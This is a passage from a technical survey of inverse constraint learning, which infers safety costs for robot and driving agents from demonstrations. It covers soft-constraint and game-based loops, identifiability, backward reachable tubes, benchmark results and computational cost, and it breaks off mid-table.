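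The alternating method did better than GAIL in the transfer test. The researchers used constraints learned from Ant to train two new agents, an Ant with two disabled legs and a point-shaped robot rewarded for circling. For the point robot, they first relearned the constraint from Ant's position alone, because the rest of Ant's state has no counterpart in that robot. Only agents trained with the alternating method's constraint reached expert-level reward. Agents trained with the other two constraints never broke the rule but earned less than agents that ignored it, which suggests that those constraints were far too restrictive. The results are encouraging, but the hidden rule was a single straight boundary, and for the point robot, using only position as input had already limited the network to rules about position.

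### When the limit applies to an average

A product of scores cannot express a budget. In the two-state driving example, the rule allows an expected discounted cost of 2, so no single use of the brake is forbidden. Gaurav and colleagues therefore learn costs that add up along a trajectory, and they fix the limit in advance. Their forward step finds the best policy within the limit and adds it to a collection $\Pi$ of all policies found so far. The constraint update then solves

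$$\max_C\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}J_C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_E)\le h_C.$$

It searches for a cost function that maximizes the lowest cost of any policy in the collection, while keeping the cost of the expert $\pi_E$ within the limit.

In the driving example, the expert brakes at 40% of bends, and the first learner, which has no constraint yet, brakes at all of them. The discounted number of braking steps is 5 for the learner and 2 for the expert. With a cost limit of 2 and costs between 0 and 1, the update assigns a cost of 1 to braking and 0 to everything else. After the next forward step, the learner brakes at 40% of bends, like the expert.

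Gaurav and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this loop ends with a policy equivalent to the expert's, if the number of policies is finite and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. But the proof does not show that the learned cost is the true one. Its key step uses a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert is exactly at the limit and every policy that earns more exceeds it. Such a cost function would reproduce the expert's behaviour while encoding only the rule that a policy must not earn more than the expert did.

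The practical algorithm gives up this guarantee. It replaces the cheapest policy with a weighted mixture of all the policies so far, and minimises

$$-J_C(\pi_{\text{mix}})+\lambda\max\{0,\;J_C(\pi_E)-h_C\},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for putting the expert over the limit. The mixture matters because a cost function trained only against the latest policy can forget why it ruled out an earlier one. Without the mixture, the algorithm was prone to diverge or go round in circles on one grid task. The algorithm also gives more weight to trajectories that look unlike the expert's, since raising the cost of expert-like behaviour works against the constraint, but this brought only a minor improvement.

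The limit affects which behaviour the cost function penalises, because the network's output cannot exceed 1. If costs could take any value, doubling both the cost function and the limit would change nothing. But if the limit in the driving example were set to 4, the update could not raise the cost of braking to 2. It would instead give straights a cost of 0.4, which would use up the rest of the limit. The car would still brake at 40% of bends, but the cost function would also penalise harmless driving. Gaurav and colleagues saw this pattern on their grids, where higher limits led to high costs for more state-action pairs.

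They compared their method with the hard-constraint loop and the GAIL variant, using 50 demonstrations per task. In the cart-pole tasks, the agent balances a pole on a cart while obeying a rule about where the cart may be or which way it may move. For the two robots, the boundary was at −1 instead of −3, which is harder because it leaves less room to move backwards. The table gives the mean squared error between the learned and true costs, averaged over five seeds.

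| Task | GAIL variant | Hard-constraint loop | Soft-constraint loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart-pole, keep right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart-pole, keep to the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The soft-constraint loop also matched the expert's pattern of visited states most closely on every task except HalfCheetah, where the hard-constraint loop did better despite learning a much less accurate cost function. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to the forward step, which failed to find the best policy under the learned cost. They also acknowledge that the hard-constraint loop may have needed more tuning for each task, so its disadvantage is probably smaller than the table suggests.

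On Grid A, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when the environment sent 10% of moves in a random direction, because the agents visited more of the grid. With 50% random moves, the demonstrations became noisy and the error returned to 0.08.

The driving experiments used recordings from German highways. From about 100 trajectories, the algorithm learned a cost that depended on a car's speed and its distance to the car in front, measured between their centres. The learned rule required a gap of roughly 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 125 to 150 metres near 40 metres per second, which is about three or four seconds of travel in both cases. The other methods learned similar gaps at the lower speed but assigned high costs to more of the states that real drivers had visited.

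In a second experiment, with about 1,000 lane changes, the soft-constraint loop learned that a car far from its target lane should not steer away from it, but a car close to it may drift either way. The other two methods found no satisfactory rule. Both learned rules are plausible, but their accuracy can't be measured from these experiments because nobody knows the drivers' true cost function.

### The loop as a game

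Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the alternation as a game between two players. One chooses a cost function that separates the learner from the expert as much as possible. The other chooses a policy that earns as much reward as it can without costing more than the expert:

$$\max_{C,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\min_\pi\;J_R(\pi_E)-J_R(\pi)+\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-J_C(\pi_E)\big).$$

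The limit is the expert's own cost, so nobody has to choose it. If the cost player uses an algorithm that does nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, a policy trained under at least one of the cost functions it produces earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the game continues. The result assumes that the true cost function is among those the cost player can choose and that each forward step finds the best policy.

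The guarantee doesn't require the demonstrator to maximize reward, as experts are usually assumed to do. It still depends on the demonstrator being safe, because the learner may incur as much cost as the demonstrator did.

In tests on the Ant robot, Kim and colleagues gave the learner 20 demonstrations and hid from it either a speed limit of 0.75 or a sloping boundary on position. After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006, and the slope of the boundary was correct to three decimal places. Both learned policies earned more reward than the expert. The policy trained with the boundary was also safer than the expert, but the one trained with the speed limit had a slightly higher true cost. Each cost function was linear and received only the relevant input, which left very little to learn. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned constraints were less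 accurate, but the resulting policies still earned more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

### Why one task forbids too much

A learner that explores widely has some chance of reaching every state, so the cost player gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit, dangerous or not. On the three roads, a maximum-entropy learner still takes the hill road 26.9% of the time after the bridge is closed, so the gradient keeps lowering the hill road's score. A learner that always chooses the best open road would switch directly from the bridge to the ring road, which matches the demonstrations, so the hill road would stay open.

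How much behavior the learned constraints forbid therefore depends partly on how random the learner is. The likelihood requires a random learner, but *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* set the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness during training, to zero on every task. This departure from the theory may have helped keep the learned constraints small.

Another way to avoid marking the hill road as unsafe is to watch drivers with different destinations. If one of them is heading for a farm on the hill, the recordings will show that the road is allowed. Kim and colleagues extend the game to several tasks that have different known rewards but share an environment and a safety rule. They train a separate policy for each task but learn one cost function for all of them. If an expert visits a state during one task, that is evidence that the state is safe in the other tasks too.

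They tested this in a maze divided into 100 cells, 36 of them wall. The robot could walk through walls at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten cells in the right-hand column was the goal of one task. The table compares the cells each method marked as wall with the true maze. Every method found all 36 wall cells, so the only errors were free cells marked as wall.

| How the constraint was learned | Free cells marked as wall, out of 64 |
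|---|---|
| From one task | 15 |
| Average of ten constraints, each from one task | 16 |
| Every cell marked by any of those ten constraints | 33 |
| From all ten tasks together | 0 |

The constraint learned from one task blocked seven of the ten goals. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them did not help, because each had already ruled out cells that the other experts used. The demonstrations have to be pooled while learning the constraint.

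In theory, identifying a cost function exactly can require as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Kim and colleagues also derive a weaker guarantee for new tasks drawn from the same distribution. For 1,000 candidate constraints, 95% confidence and an error of one tenth of the task's length, their formula gives about 2,100 tasks. The maze needed only ten because its experts passed through so much of the free space.

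### Replacing the learner

Recent work often still compares the expert with the learner but obtains the learner's trajectories differently. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) starts with a reference controller that can do the task but ignores safety. A control barrier function defines a region that the system can always stay inside, and a safety filter changes the controller's action only when the action would break that guarantee.

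Their forward step needs no reinforcement learning. It follows the reference controller until the learned cost marks the next state as unsafe, then picks the closest action that avoids that state. The constraint update trains a network to tell the resulting states from the expert's. After the last round, the network labels new trajectories as safe or unsafe, and these labels train the barrier function.

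This worked well on simple systems but less well on a simulated quadrotor. With a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, the filter had a collision rate of 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for a filter trained on true labels. On the quadrotor, the rates were 17.1% and 1.5%. Retraining the barrier function in every round, instead of searching a coarse grid of actions, lowered the quadrotor's rate to 9.3%, so the grid search explains only part of the gap. The results also depended heavily on the threshold score above which a state counts as unsafe, which Yang and Sibai recommend tuning on validation data.

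Their method relies on a proof by Mohamad Qadri and colleagues that an ideal loop learns a forbidden set containing both failures and every state from which failure has become unavoidable, such as driving towards a wall too fast to stop. That set is useful for a safety filter, but it ties the constraint to the demonstrator's vehicle. A lorry with weaker brakes would need to avoid more states than the car used in the demonstrations.

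Early in the loop, the rule has not yet been learned, so the policies will often break it. This is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. Zhang and colleagues avoid such trials by learning a local model of the system's dynamics from safe demonstrations. They use the model to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and the algorithm treats these as evidence of what the expert was avoiding. The algorithm also uses the conditions for a constrained optimum, which imply that if a small change would have increased the reward, a constraint must have been blocking it. Both kinds of evidence depend on the demonstrator being close to optimal, so the method avoids risky exploration but again requires the assumption that Kim and colleagues relaxed.

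### Choosing a version

A hard constraint suits rules that no run may break, if the environment is predictable and the demonstrations are clean. A soft constraint can represent a budget and tolerate an occasional violation by the demonstrator, but it does little to limit the worst runs. For example, an average limit of 3 units of energy allows one run in a hundred to use 300 units if the others use none. Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, extends the loop to limits on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. Allowing at most one run in 200 to use more than 3 units would rule out that case.

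The designer must also decide whether to judge single steps or whole trajectories. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) argue that judging a trajectory by the product of its step scores is too strict. A 200-step trajectory that scores 0.99 at every step scores only 0.13 overall. One unfamiliar step can give the whole trajectory a low score, leaving the agent no incentive to return to safety. Their algorithm instead estimates the long-term value of each action, counting task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere, so an agent that strays can learn to come back. However, the algorithm produces a policy and no explicit constraint, so it does not suit someone who wants to inspect the constraint or reuse it for another agent.

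Regularisation only weakly limits how much the network forbids. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* subtracts $\delta\,(1-\zeta_\theta)$ for each sampled trajectory, with $\delta$ below 1. If the penalty is averaged in the same way as the likelihood, the downward push on a road that only the learner takes is multiplied by $1-\delta\zeta_\theta$. At the paper's usual setting of 0.5, the penalty at most halves the push. The Ant experiments suggest that restricting the network's inputs is more effective, but the network then cannot learn a rule that depends on a missing input. Gaurav proposes choosing the inputs with a statistical test rather than by hand.

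When the same constraint applies to several tasks, using demonstrations from all of them is the most direct way to keep the learned constraint from being too restrictive. Kim and colleagues' method requires the reward for each task and a record of which demonstrations belong to it. The grouping method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* needs no such record. It estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each group of demonstrators, uses those probabilities to update the groups' reward weights, and then adds forbidden states that make the whole data set more likely. The designer must choose the number of groups in advance, and the method learns only hard constraints in small discrete worlds. For a continuous system with unlabelled demonstrators, the designer would have to combine this grouping step with one of the neural loops.

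## Checking whether a learned cost function is right

An agent trained under a learned cost function can reproduce the demonstrations perfectly even when the cost function is wrong. The error may appear only when the road, the vehicle or the task changes, and handling such changes is usually the reason to learn a cost function instead of copying the driver.

### Different costs, same behaviour

In the two-state driving example, the true cost is 1 for braking at a bend and the limit is 2. Suppose a learner instead infers a cost of 1 for every bend, or 2 if the car brakes there, with a limit of 7. Every policy spends 5 discounted steps at bends, so the inferred cost is 5 higher than the true cost for every policy. The limit is also 5 higher, so both versions allow exactly the same policies, and no amount of driving on that road can distinguish them.

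On a mountain road where 80% of states are bends, the car spends 8 discounted steps at bends, and the true rule lets it brake at a quarter of them. Under the learned rule, the car incurs a cost of 8 even if it never brakes, so no policy meets the limit. On a straighter road with 30% bends, the learned rule is too loose because it lets the car brake at every bend, for a total cost of 6, while the true rule allows braking at only two thirds of them.

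Apart from a constant, the extra term is a form of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described for rewards in 1999. For any function $\eta$ of the state, adding $\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\eta(s')]$ at each step changes every policy's total by the same amount, because the terms cancel from one step to the next. The cancellation depends on the transition probabilities, so a term that shifts all policies' totals equally on one road may not do so on another.

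Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much freedom remains in the mirror-image problem, where the learner knows the costs and limits and infers the reward. They assume that some policy meets the limits with room to spare. If the expert also maximises reward plus entropy (with an entropy weight of 1), its policy $\pi_E$ is optimal for exactly those rewards that have the form

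$$R(s,a)=\ln\pi_E(a|s)+\big[\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\,\eta(s')\big]+\sum_i\xi_i\,C_i(s,a),\qquad \xi_i\ge 0,$$

where $\xi_i$ is zero for any constraint that the expert does not use up. Without active constraints, the demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping. Each active constraint adds another degree of freedom. So do regularisers that allow the expert to drop an action entirely, because the reward for an unused action could be arbitrarily low.

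The paper's smallest example has one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. The expert would choose the second action 88% of the time, but a constraint allows it at most 75% of the time, so the expert chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the constraint infers a reward gap of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$, while one who does can conclude only that the gap is at least that large.

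In constraint learning the reward is known, so the same formula can be solved for the penalty. If the known reward gap is 2 and the demonstrator's choices imply a gap of about 1.1, the difference of 0.9 is the multiplier times the cost. The demonstrations determine this product, up to shaping, but not its two factors, because a larger cost with a smaller multiplier gives the same product. The product also depends on how random the demonstrator is assumed to be. An unconstrained demonstrator with an entropy weight of 1.8 instead of 1 would also choose the second action 75% of the time.

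### When rewards and constraints stand in for each other

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with a strictly convex regulariser such as entropy, a constrained task has the same solution as an unconstrained one with reward $R-\sum_i\xi_iC_i$. A learner that ignored the constraints and fitted this combined reward would therefore reproduce the expert, but the reward would be wrong if a limit changed. In the two-action example, lifting the constraint should raise the second action's share to 88%, but an agent with the combined reward would keep it at 75%.

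They also prove that an inferred reward transfers if and only if it matches the expert's reward up to a constant. Transfer here means that the inferred reward leads to the right behaviour under every limit and under all transition probabilities close to the original ones. The theorem requires the expert to be optimal for some reward that the learner considers. It also requires a strictly convex regulariser, such as entropy, whose gradient grows without bound as any action's probability approaches zero. If there is more than one state and the learner considers every possible reward, this kind of transfer is impossible.

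The remedy is to consider fewer rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and no nonzero combination of those features equals a combination of shaping terms and safety costs, the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. A designer can check this condition before collecting any data, because it depends only on the features, the transitions and the known costs. Considering fewer cost functions also helps when learning constraints. In the driving example, if the designer allows only costs proportional to braking, the learner cannot add a cost for bends.

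These results assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. With finite data, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee only that the learned reward leads to a policy close to the expert's in the original environment. For ten features bounded by 1, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 19,000 trajectories of 42 steps. This is a worst-case figure, and practical methods use far fewer trajectories, but even 19,000 would not guarantee transfer.

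Most methods take the reward as given, so they don't have to separate it from the constraints. The method in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) instead attributes as much of the demonstrated behaviour as possible to a task reward and treats the rest as the constraint. This produces a definite split, but there is no way to tell from the demonstrations whether it is correct.

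Errors in the reward can also cause constraint violations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in their method with a neural network trained to predict it. On a simulated Ant with a limit on its joint speeds, violations rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the reward's gradients as well reduced violations only to 67, and this required the true reward formula.

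### The learned rule depends on the vehicle

Yang and Sibai's safety filter relies on a forbidden set that includes every state from which failure is unavoidable. Control theorists call these states the backward reachable tube, and they call the states where failure has already happened the failure set. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that the best policies that avoid the failure set are also the best policies that avoid the tube. Any policy that enters the tube ends in failure, so a policy that avoids the failure set must stay out of the tube too. The converse holds because the tube contains the failure set. Demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two sets the demonstrator was trying to avoid.

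Qadri and colleagues then prove that one round of an idealised learning loop recovers the tube. The first learner has no constraint and acts randomly enough to visit every state. The expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The best classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat C(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{E}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each policy visits the state. The score is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. The proof requires a perfect solver and an expert whose randomness covers the entire safe region. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and the formula gives those an infinite score too. Pooling demonstrations from several tasks reduces this problem by covering more of the region.

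A constraint learned from one vehicle can be wrong for another. A vehicle that brakes at $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s needs 10 m. A constraint learned from its driver forbids being closer than 10 m to a wall at that speed. A lorry that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. If its controller uses the same constraint and checks only whether the present state is allowed, it will accept a distance of 15 m, where a crash is already certain. A sports car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 5 m, so the constraint is too strict for it.

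The lorry is safe if its planner must satisfy the learned rule along the whole path. A lorry that started braking at 15 m would be too close for its speed before it reached the wall, so the planner has to start braking at 20 m. The rule excludes no path that is safe for the lorry, because the car could follow any such path by braking more gently, so the path never enters the car's tube. Qadri and colleagues argue that a less agile vehicle would be overcautious, but this is wrong when the original vehicle can do everything the new one can. The sports car, however, has to start braking 5 m earlier than it needs to.

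Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, using about 200 start-goal pairs. One version of the car could change speed and direction about twice as fast as the other. The learned sets resembled the true tubes, which the researchers computed separately on a grid of 8 million cells. The less agile car had the larger set, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used agile robots, so they could easily give the impression that constraint learning recovers the obstacle itself.

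Qadri and colleagues propose, but do not test, making the rule independent of the vehicle by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that all of them avoid. For the car and the sports car at 10 m/s, that leaves a forbidden distance of 5 m. Adding vehicles with stronger brakes would shrink this distance towards zero. They also suggest learning from features that mean the same thing for every vehicle. If the learner receives the distance to the wall divided by the vehicle's stopping distance, the rule is to keep this ratio above 1, which works for both the lorry and the sports car.

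Demonstrations from varied vehicles are expensive to collect, so it helps to choose them well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first collects demonstrations under every available set of dynamics, then chooses further ones to reduce uncertainty about the expert's reward. Its guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that does not depend on how many sets of dynamics are available. Nobody appears to have proved the same guarantee for inferring constraints instead of rewards.

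### Demonstrators who ignore the rule or never heard of it

All these results assume that the demonstrator knows the rule and obeys it. A baseline policy may not know the rule or obey it. The player in the racing game, for example, was never told about the braking limit. If that player stays within the limit, it may be out of habit, in which case the recordings would look the same even if there were no limit.

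Suppose ten recordings of one driver all avoid the bridge. An expert would take an open bridge 66.5% of the time, so the chance of an expert avoiding it all ten times is about 0.00002. Now suppose there is an even chance that the driver is not an expert and avoids all bridges out of habit. The recordings then have a probability of 1 if the bridge is closed and just over 0.5 if it is open. A learner that starts with even odds on the bridge being closed can be only 67% sure that it is, and a thousand more recordings of the same driver avoiding it would not change that. Ten recordings that avoid the bridge, each from a different driver with independent habits, would raise the figure to 98%.

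Crossings do more harm than habits, since a single crossing stops the greedy method from forbidding the bridge. Methods that average over many demonstrations cope better with occasional slips. But people who don't know the rule will break it wherever doing so increases their reward, so the violations will cluster where the learner most needs examples of the rule being followed.

### Testing against a known rule

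To measure a learned cost function's accuracy directly, researchers need to know the true rule. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added rules to simulated environments, trained expert agents that knew the rules, and gave the experts' demonstrations to learners that had to infer them. The benchmark has five robot tasks with limits on position and a highway simulator built from recorded German traffic, where the rule is either a speed limit of 40 m/s or a minimum gap of 20 m. The benchmark measures the share of trajectories that break the true rule and the feasible reward, which is the reward an agent collects before its first violation.

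The researchers compared the maximum-entropy loop from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with the GAIL variant, which adds a penalty directly to the reward, and with a classifier. They also tested their own variational method. It replaces the loop's single score for each state and action with a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The method fits these distributions to the demonstrations while keeping them close to a prior. Each cell in the table gives the violation rate, then the feasible reward.

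| Task | GAIL variant | Classifier | Maximum-entropy loop | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
| Walker | 0%; 28 | 0%; 49 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 | 88%; 64 | 59%; 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14%; −19.3 | 33%; −0.3 | 31%; 1.0 | 24%; −0.9 |
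| Highway, gap | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.8 | 41%; 2.2 | 31%; 4.6 |

A low violation rate alone is weak evidence that a learned cost function is right. On Walker, the GAIL variant never broke the rule but earned less than a quarter of the maximum-entropy loop's reward. On the highway, it had the fewest violations of the tested rule but often drove off the road. The variational method did best overall, but the maximum-entropy loop earned more reward on Walker and the GAIL variant did better on Swimmer. The variational method's Walker reward also had a standard deviation as large as its mean.

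Some tasks are hard mainly for reasons other than inference. In the pendulum task, the cart earns the full reward only to the left of −0.01 and must not pass −0.015, so it has to balance its pole within a narrow strip. In the highway task, the required gap is easier to maintain than a realistic one. The researchers tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even agents that knew the rule kept leaving the road to maintain them.

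To test the effect of demonstrations that contain violations, the researchers inserted random actions into the expert's behaviour until 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories contained one. Violations by the trained agents rose and feasible reward fell, most sharply for the GAIL variant and the classifier. The maximum-entropy loop was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%. Random slips are a milder test than a baseline policy that breaks the rule deliberately or out of ignorance, so these results probably understate the danger of learning from such a policy.

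Random dynamics did less damage, and the methods generally tolerated Gaussian noise in the robots' movements until its scale reached about 0.1. Moderate noise sometimes reduced violations for the classifier and the maximum-entropy loop, because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

The benchmark's most revealing test is a 7-by-7 grid, where the researchers could draw the learned constraint next to the true one. Most methods produced a policy that closely matched the expert's, but in most settings the learned constraint covered more cells than the true one. Violation rates and rewards on the original task could not have revealed this error, because the expert had no reason to enter the extra cells. Trying the learned constraint on a new task can reveal this kind of error, as it did for the GAIL variant when its constraint was transferred from Ant to other robots.

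A weaker version of the same test does not require the true rule. If the learned constraint rejects demonstrations that the learner has not seen, especially ones from experts with other goals, it is probably too strict. Checking whether it is too loose is harder, because safe demonstrations never contain the behaviour it ought to reject. Experts would have to judge trajectories that the constraint allows but no one has driven.

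### Attaching a confidence to the constraint

A posterior distribution over constraints shows where the demonstrations leave the constraints uncertain, but many methods reduce it to its average. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that an average does not become more cautious when data are scarce. Their method describes each trajectory by the share of people who would judge it safe, and models the uncertainty about that share with a Beta distribution. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method uses the highest value that the true share meets or exceeds with that confidence.

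For example, Beta distributions with parameters (5, 1) and (50, 10) both have a mean of 0.83, but the second represents ten times as much evidence. At 90% confidence, the method would use a share of 0.63 for the first and about 0.77 for the second. The constraint is meant to be at least as strict as the true one with the chosen probability, and it can relax as demonstrations accumulate.

At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% during training on all of the benchmark's robot tasks except the pendulum. On Walker, with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. These results are consistent with the method's guarantee but do not prove it. An agent may never exploit a constraint that is too loose, so a violation rate below 30% does not show that the constraint is strict enough 70% of the time.

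The method also lets the user test whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a target reward and collects more demonstrations if the policy trained under the cautious constraint falls short. On Walker, higher targets required more demonstrations, as expected. But a policy can also fall short because training went badly or because the true constraint makes the target unreachable, and then more demonstrations would not help. The probabilities assume an expert demonstrator, so a high confidence level does not protect against a baseline policy that ignored the rule.

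### Judging states the expert never visited

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) test the learned constraint itself as well as the policies it produces. They also prove when their method is right to treat simulated alternatives that yield more reward as forbidden. If the expert is globally optimal, and another sequence of actions from the same state yields more reward than the expert's even when followed by the best legal continuation, that sequence must break the constraint somewhere.

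In practice, the method has to estimate both the dynamics and the value of the continuation. On five robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the alternatives it marked contained a real violation. On Walker, however, about 74% of states in the benchmark's ordinary data broke the rule, so marking states at random would also have been right much of the time.

In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the true and predicted unsafe regions, defined as their shared area divided by the total area they cover together. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method, ICSDICE, which also received data that could include violations. Every method's predicted unsafe region was the 15% of the maze it scored as most dangerous, so the test shows whether a method finds the right shape but not much about its threshold.

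In the robot tests, the researchers measured these two abilities separately. Using states from data that had not been used to learn the constraint, they compared the share that the learned constraint allowed with the share that was really safe. They also measured the AUC, the probability that the learned constraint gives a random forbidden state a higher score than a random allowed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

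| Task and hidden rule | Really safe | Allowed by learned constraint | AUC | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 68% | 0.831 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 53% | 0.616 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 24% | 0.602 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 36% | 0.993 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 20% | 0.705 | 74.3 |

The learned constraint was too strict on every task. Its accuracy was also only weakly related to the number of violations, so judging the constraints by the resulting policies would have ranked them in the wrong order. HalfCheetah had the best AUC but the second-highest violation count, while the Ant with limited joint speeds had few violations even though its constraint ranked states only slightly better than chance.

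A good AUC is not enough either. When the researchers trained the constraint only on the simulated alternatives, its average AUC was 0.778, slightly higher than the full method's 0.749, but it rejected every state in the test data. The full method also uses the expert's own states, which help set a useful threshold.

The full method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. The constraint learner used no unsafe data, but the researchers trained the final policies on a mix of safe and unsafe data, after removing the states that the learned constraint rejected. If the demonstrator is only a baseline policy, however, the method would mark many higher-reward alternatives as forbidden even though they are legal.

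## The computational cost of learning a cost function

The alternating loop trains a policy each time it changes its guess at the cost function, and this training is usually the slowest part. The game that Kim and colleagues describe shows how the work nests when it is written with the combined reward $R-\lambda C$:

$$\max_{C}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[J_{R-\lambda C}(\pi_E)-J_{R-\lambda C}(\pi)\big].$$

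The outer level chooses a cost function, the middle level a multiplier and the inner level a policy. A program that followed this nesting literally would fix a cost function, pick a multiplier, train a policy until it stopped improving, then adjust the multiplier and train again. It would change the cost function only after finding the right multiplier, and would then have to restart the search for a multiplier.

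The search has to start over because the right multiplier depends on the cost function. In the two-state driving example, braking has a cost of 1 and the right multiplier is 2. If a constraint update halves the cost of braking and the limit stays at 2, the right multiplier rises to 4.

### Counting the steps

Practical algorithms adjust the multiplier while the policy is still training. The multiplier is a single number, so updating it takes almost no arithmetic, but the policy has to chase a moving penalty and may need more updates to settle. The number of environment steps is then

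$$\text{constraint updates}\times\frac{\text{policy updates}}{\text{forward step}}\times\frac{\text{environment steps}}{\text{policy update}}.$$

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) ran experiments on simulated robots with 1,000 constraint updates, 5,000 policy updates per constraint update, and one environment step per policy update, for a total of 5 million environment steps. Training three random seeds took about a day and a half on a machine with one graphics processor and six CPUs. Their method has no Lagrange multiplier, but it still alternates between constraint updates and policy training. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the forward step as typically very time-consuming but does not give its length, so the total number of environment steps can't be calculated from the published settings.

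The total would be much larger if every forward step began with an untrained policy. If a robot needs 1 million steps to learn its task from scratch, retraining it for each of 1,000 constraint updates would take a billion steps. Hugessen and colleagues instead keep one policy throughout and train it for 5,000 more steps per constraint update. This warm start works when a small change in the cost function requires only a small change in behaviour. However, the policy may not have fully adapted to the current cost function when the algorithm compares it with the expert.

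Importance sampling reduces the number of forward steps by letting several constraint updates share each one. With ten updates per forward step, 1,000 updates need only 100 forward steps, and the total in the example falls from a billion steps to 100 million. The reduction is at most tenfold in this setting, because early stopping can end a round before all ten updates are done. The algorithm also collects new trajectories before each constraint update, but this takes much less time than training a policy.

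### Four kinds of expense

A claim that constraint learning is expensive may refer to processor time, environment steps, demonstrations or unsafe behaviour during training. A method that reduces one of these can increase another.

An environment step takes a little processor time in a simulator, but on a real car it takes driving time. A car that chose ten actions a second would have to drive for 139 hours to complete 5 million steps. Reusing old experience can reduce the driving needed, but it requires more computation per step. Hugessen and colleagues store up to a million past steps and draw 128 of them for each policy update, recalculating their costs with the latest cost function. Since they make one update per new step, each step contributes to about 128 updates on average.

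Demonstrations usually make up a small share of the data. The 45 demonstrations for the Ant robot in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* contained 22,500 steps, less than half a percent of 5 million steps. At ten actions a second, 22,500 steps of driving would take about 38 minutes. But an expert who knows the rule has to provide the demonstrations, and if experts are scarce, the demonstrations may be the most expensive part of the project.

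Some useful training techniques would cause unsafe behaviour on a real machine. In some versions of their method, Hugessen and colleagues first train the policy for 500,000 steps on the reward alone, because this helps it learn. This is sensible in a simulator, but a real car would have to drive for almost 14 hours without the learned rule.

### How many samples the inference needs

Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to guarantee a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. Yue, Li and Liu (2025) derive such guarantees for constraint learning in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Many cost functions explain the same behaviour, so Yue, Li and Liu measure the error of the whole set, which they call the feasible cost set, instead of picking one function.

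An action's reward advantage is the extra reward from taking it once and then following the expert, compared with following the expert all along. Its cost advantage is the same difference in cost. A cost function belongs to the feasible set if it meets these conditions in every state:

| What the expert does | Reward advantage of the action | Required cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes takes the action | Any | Zero |
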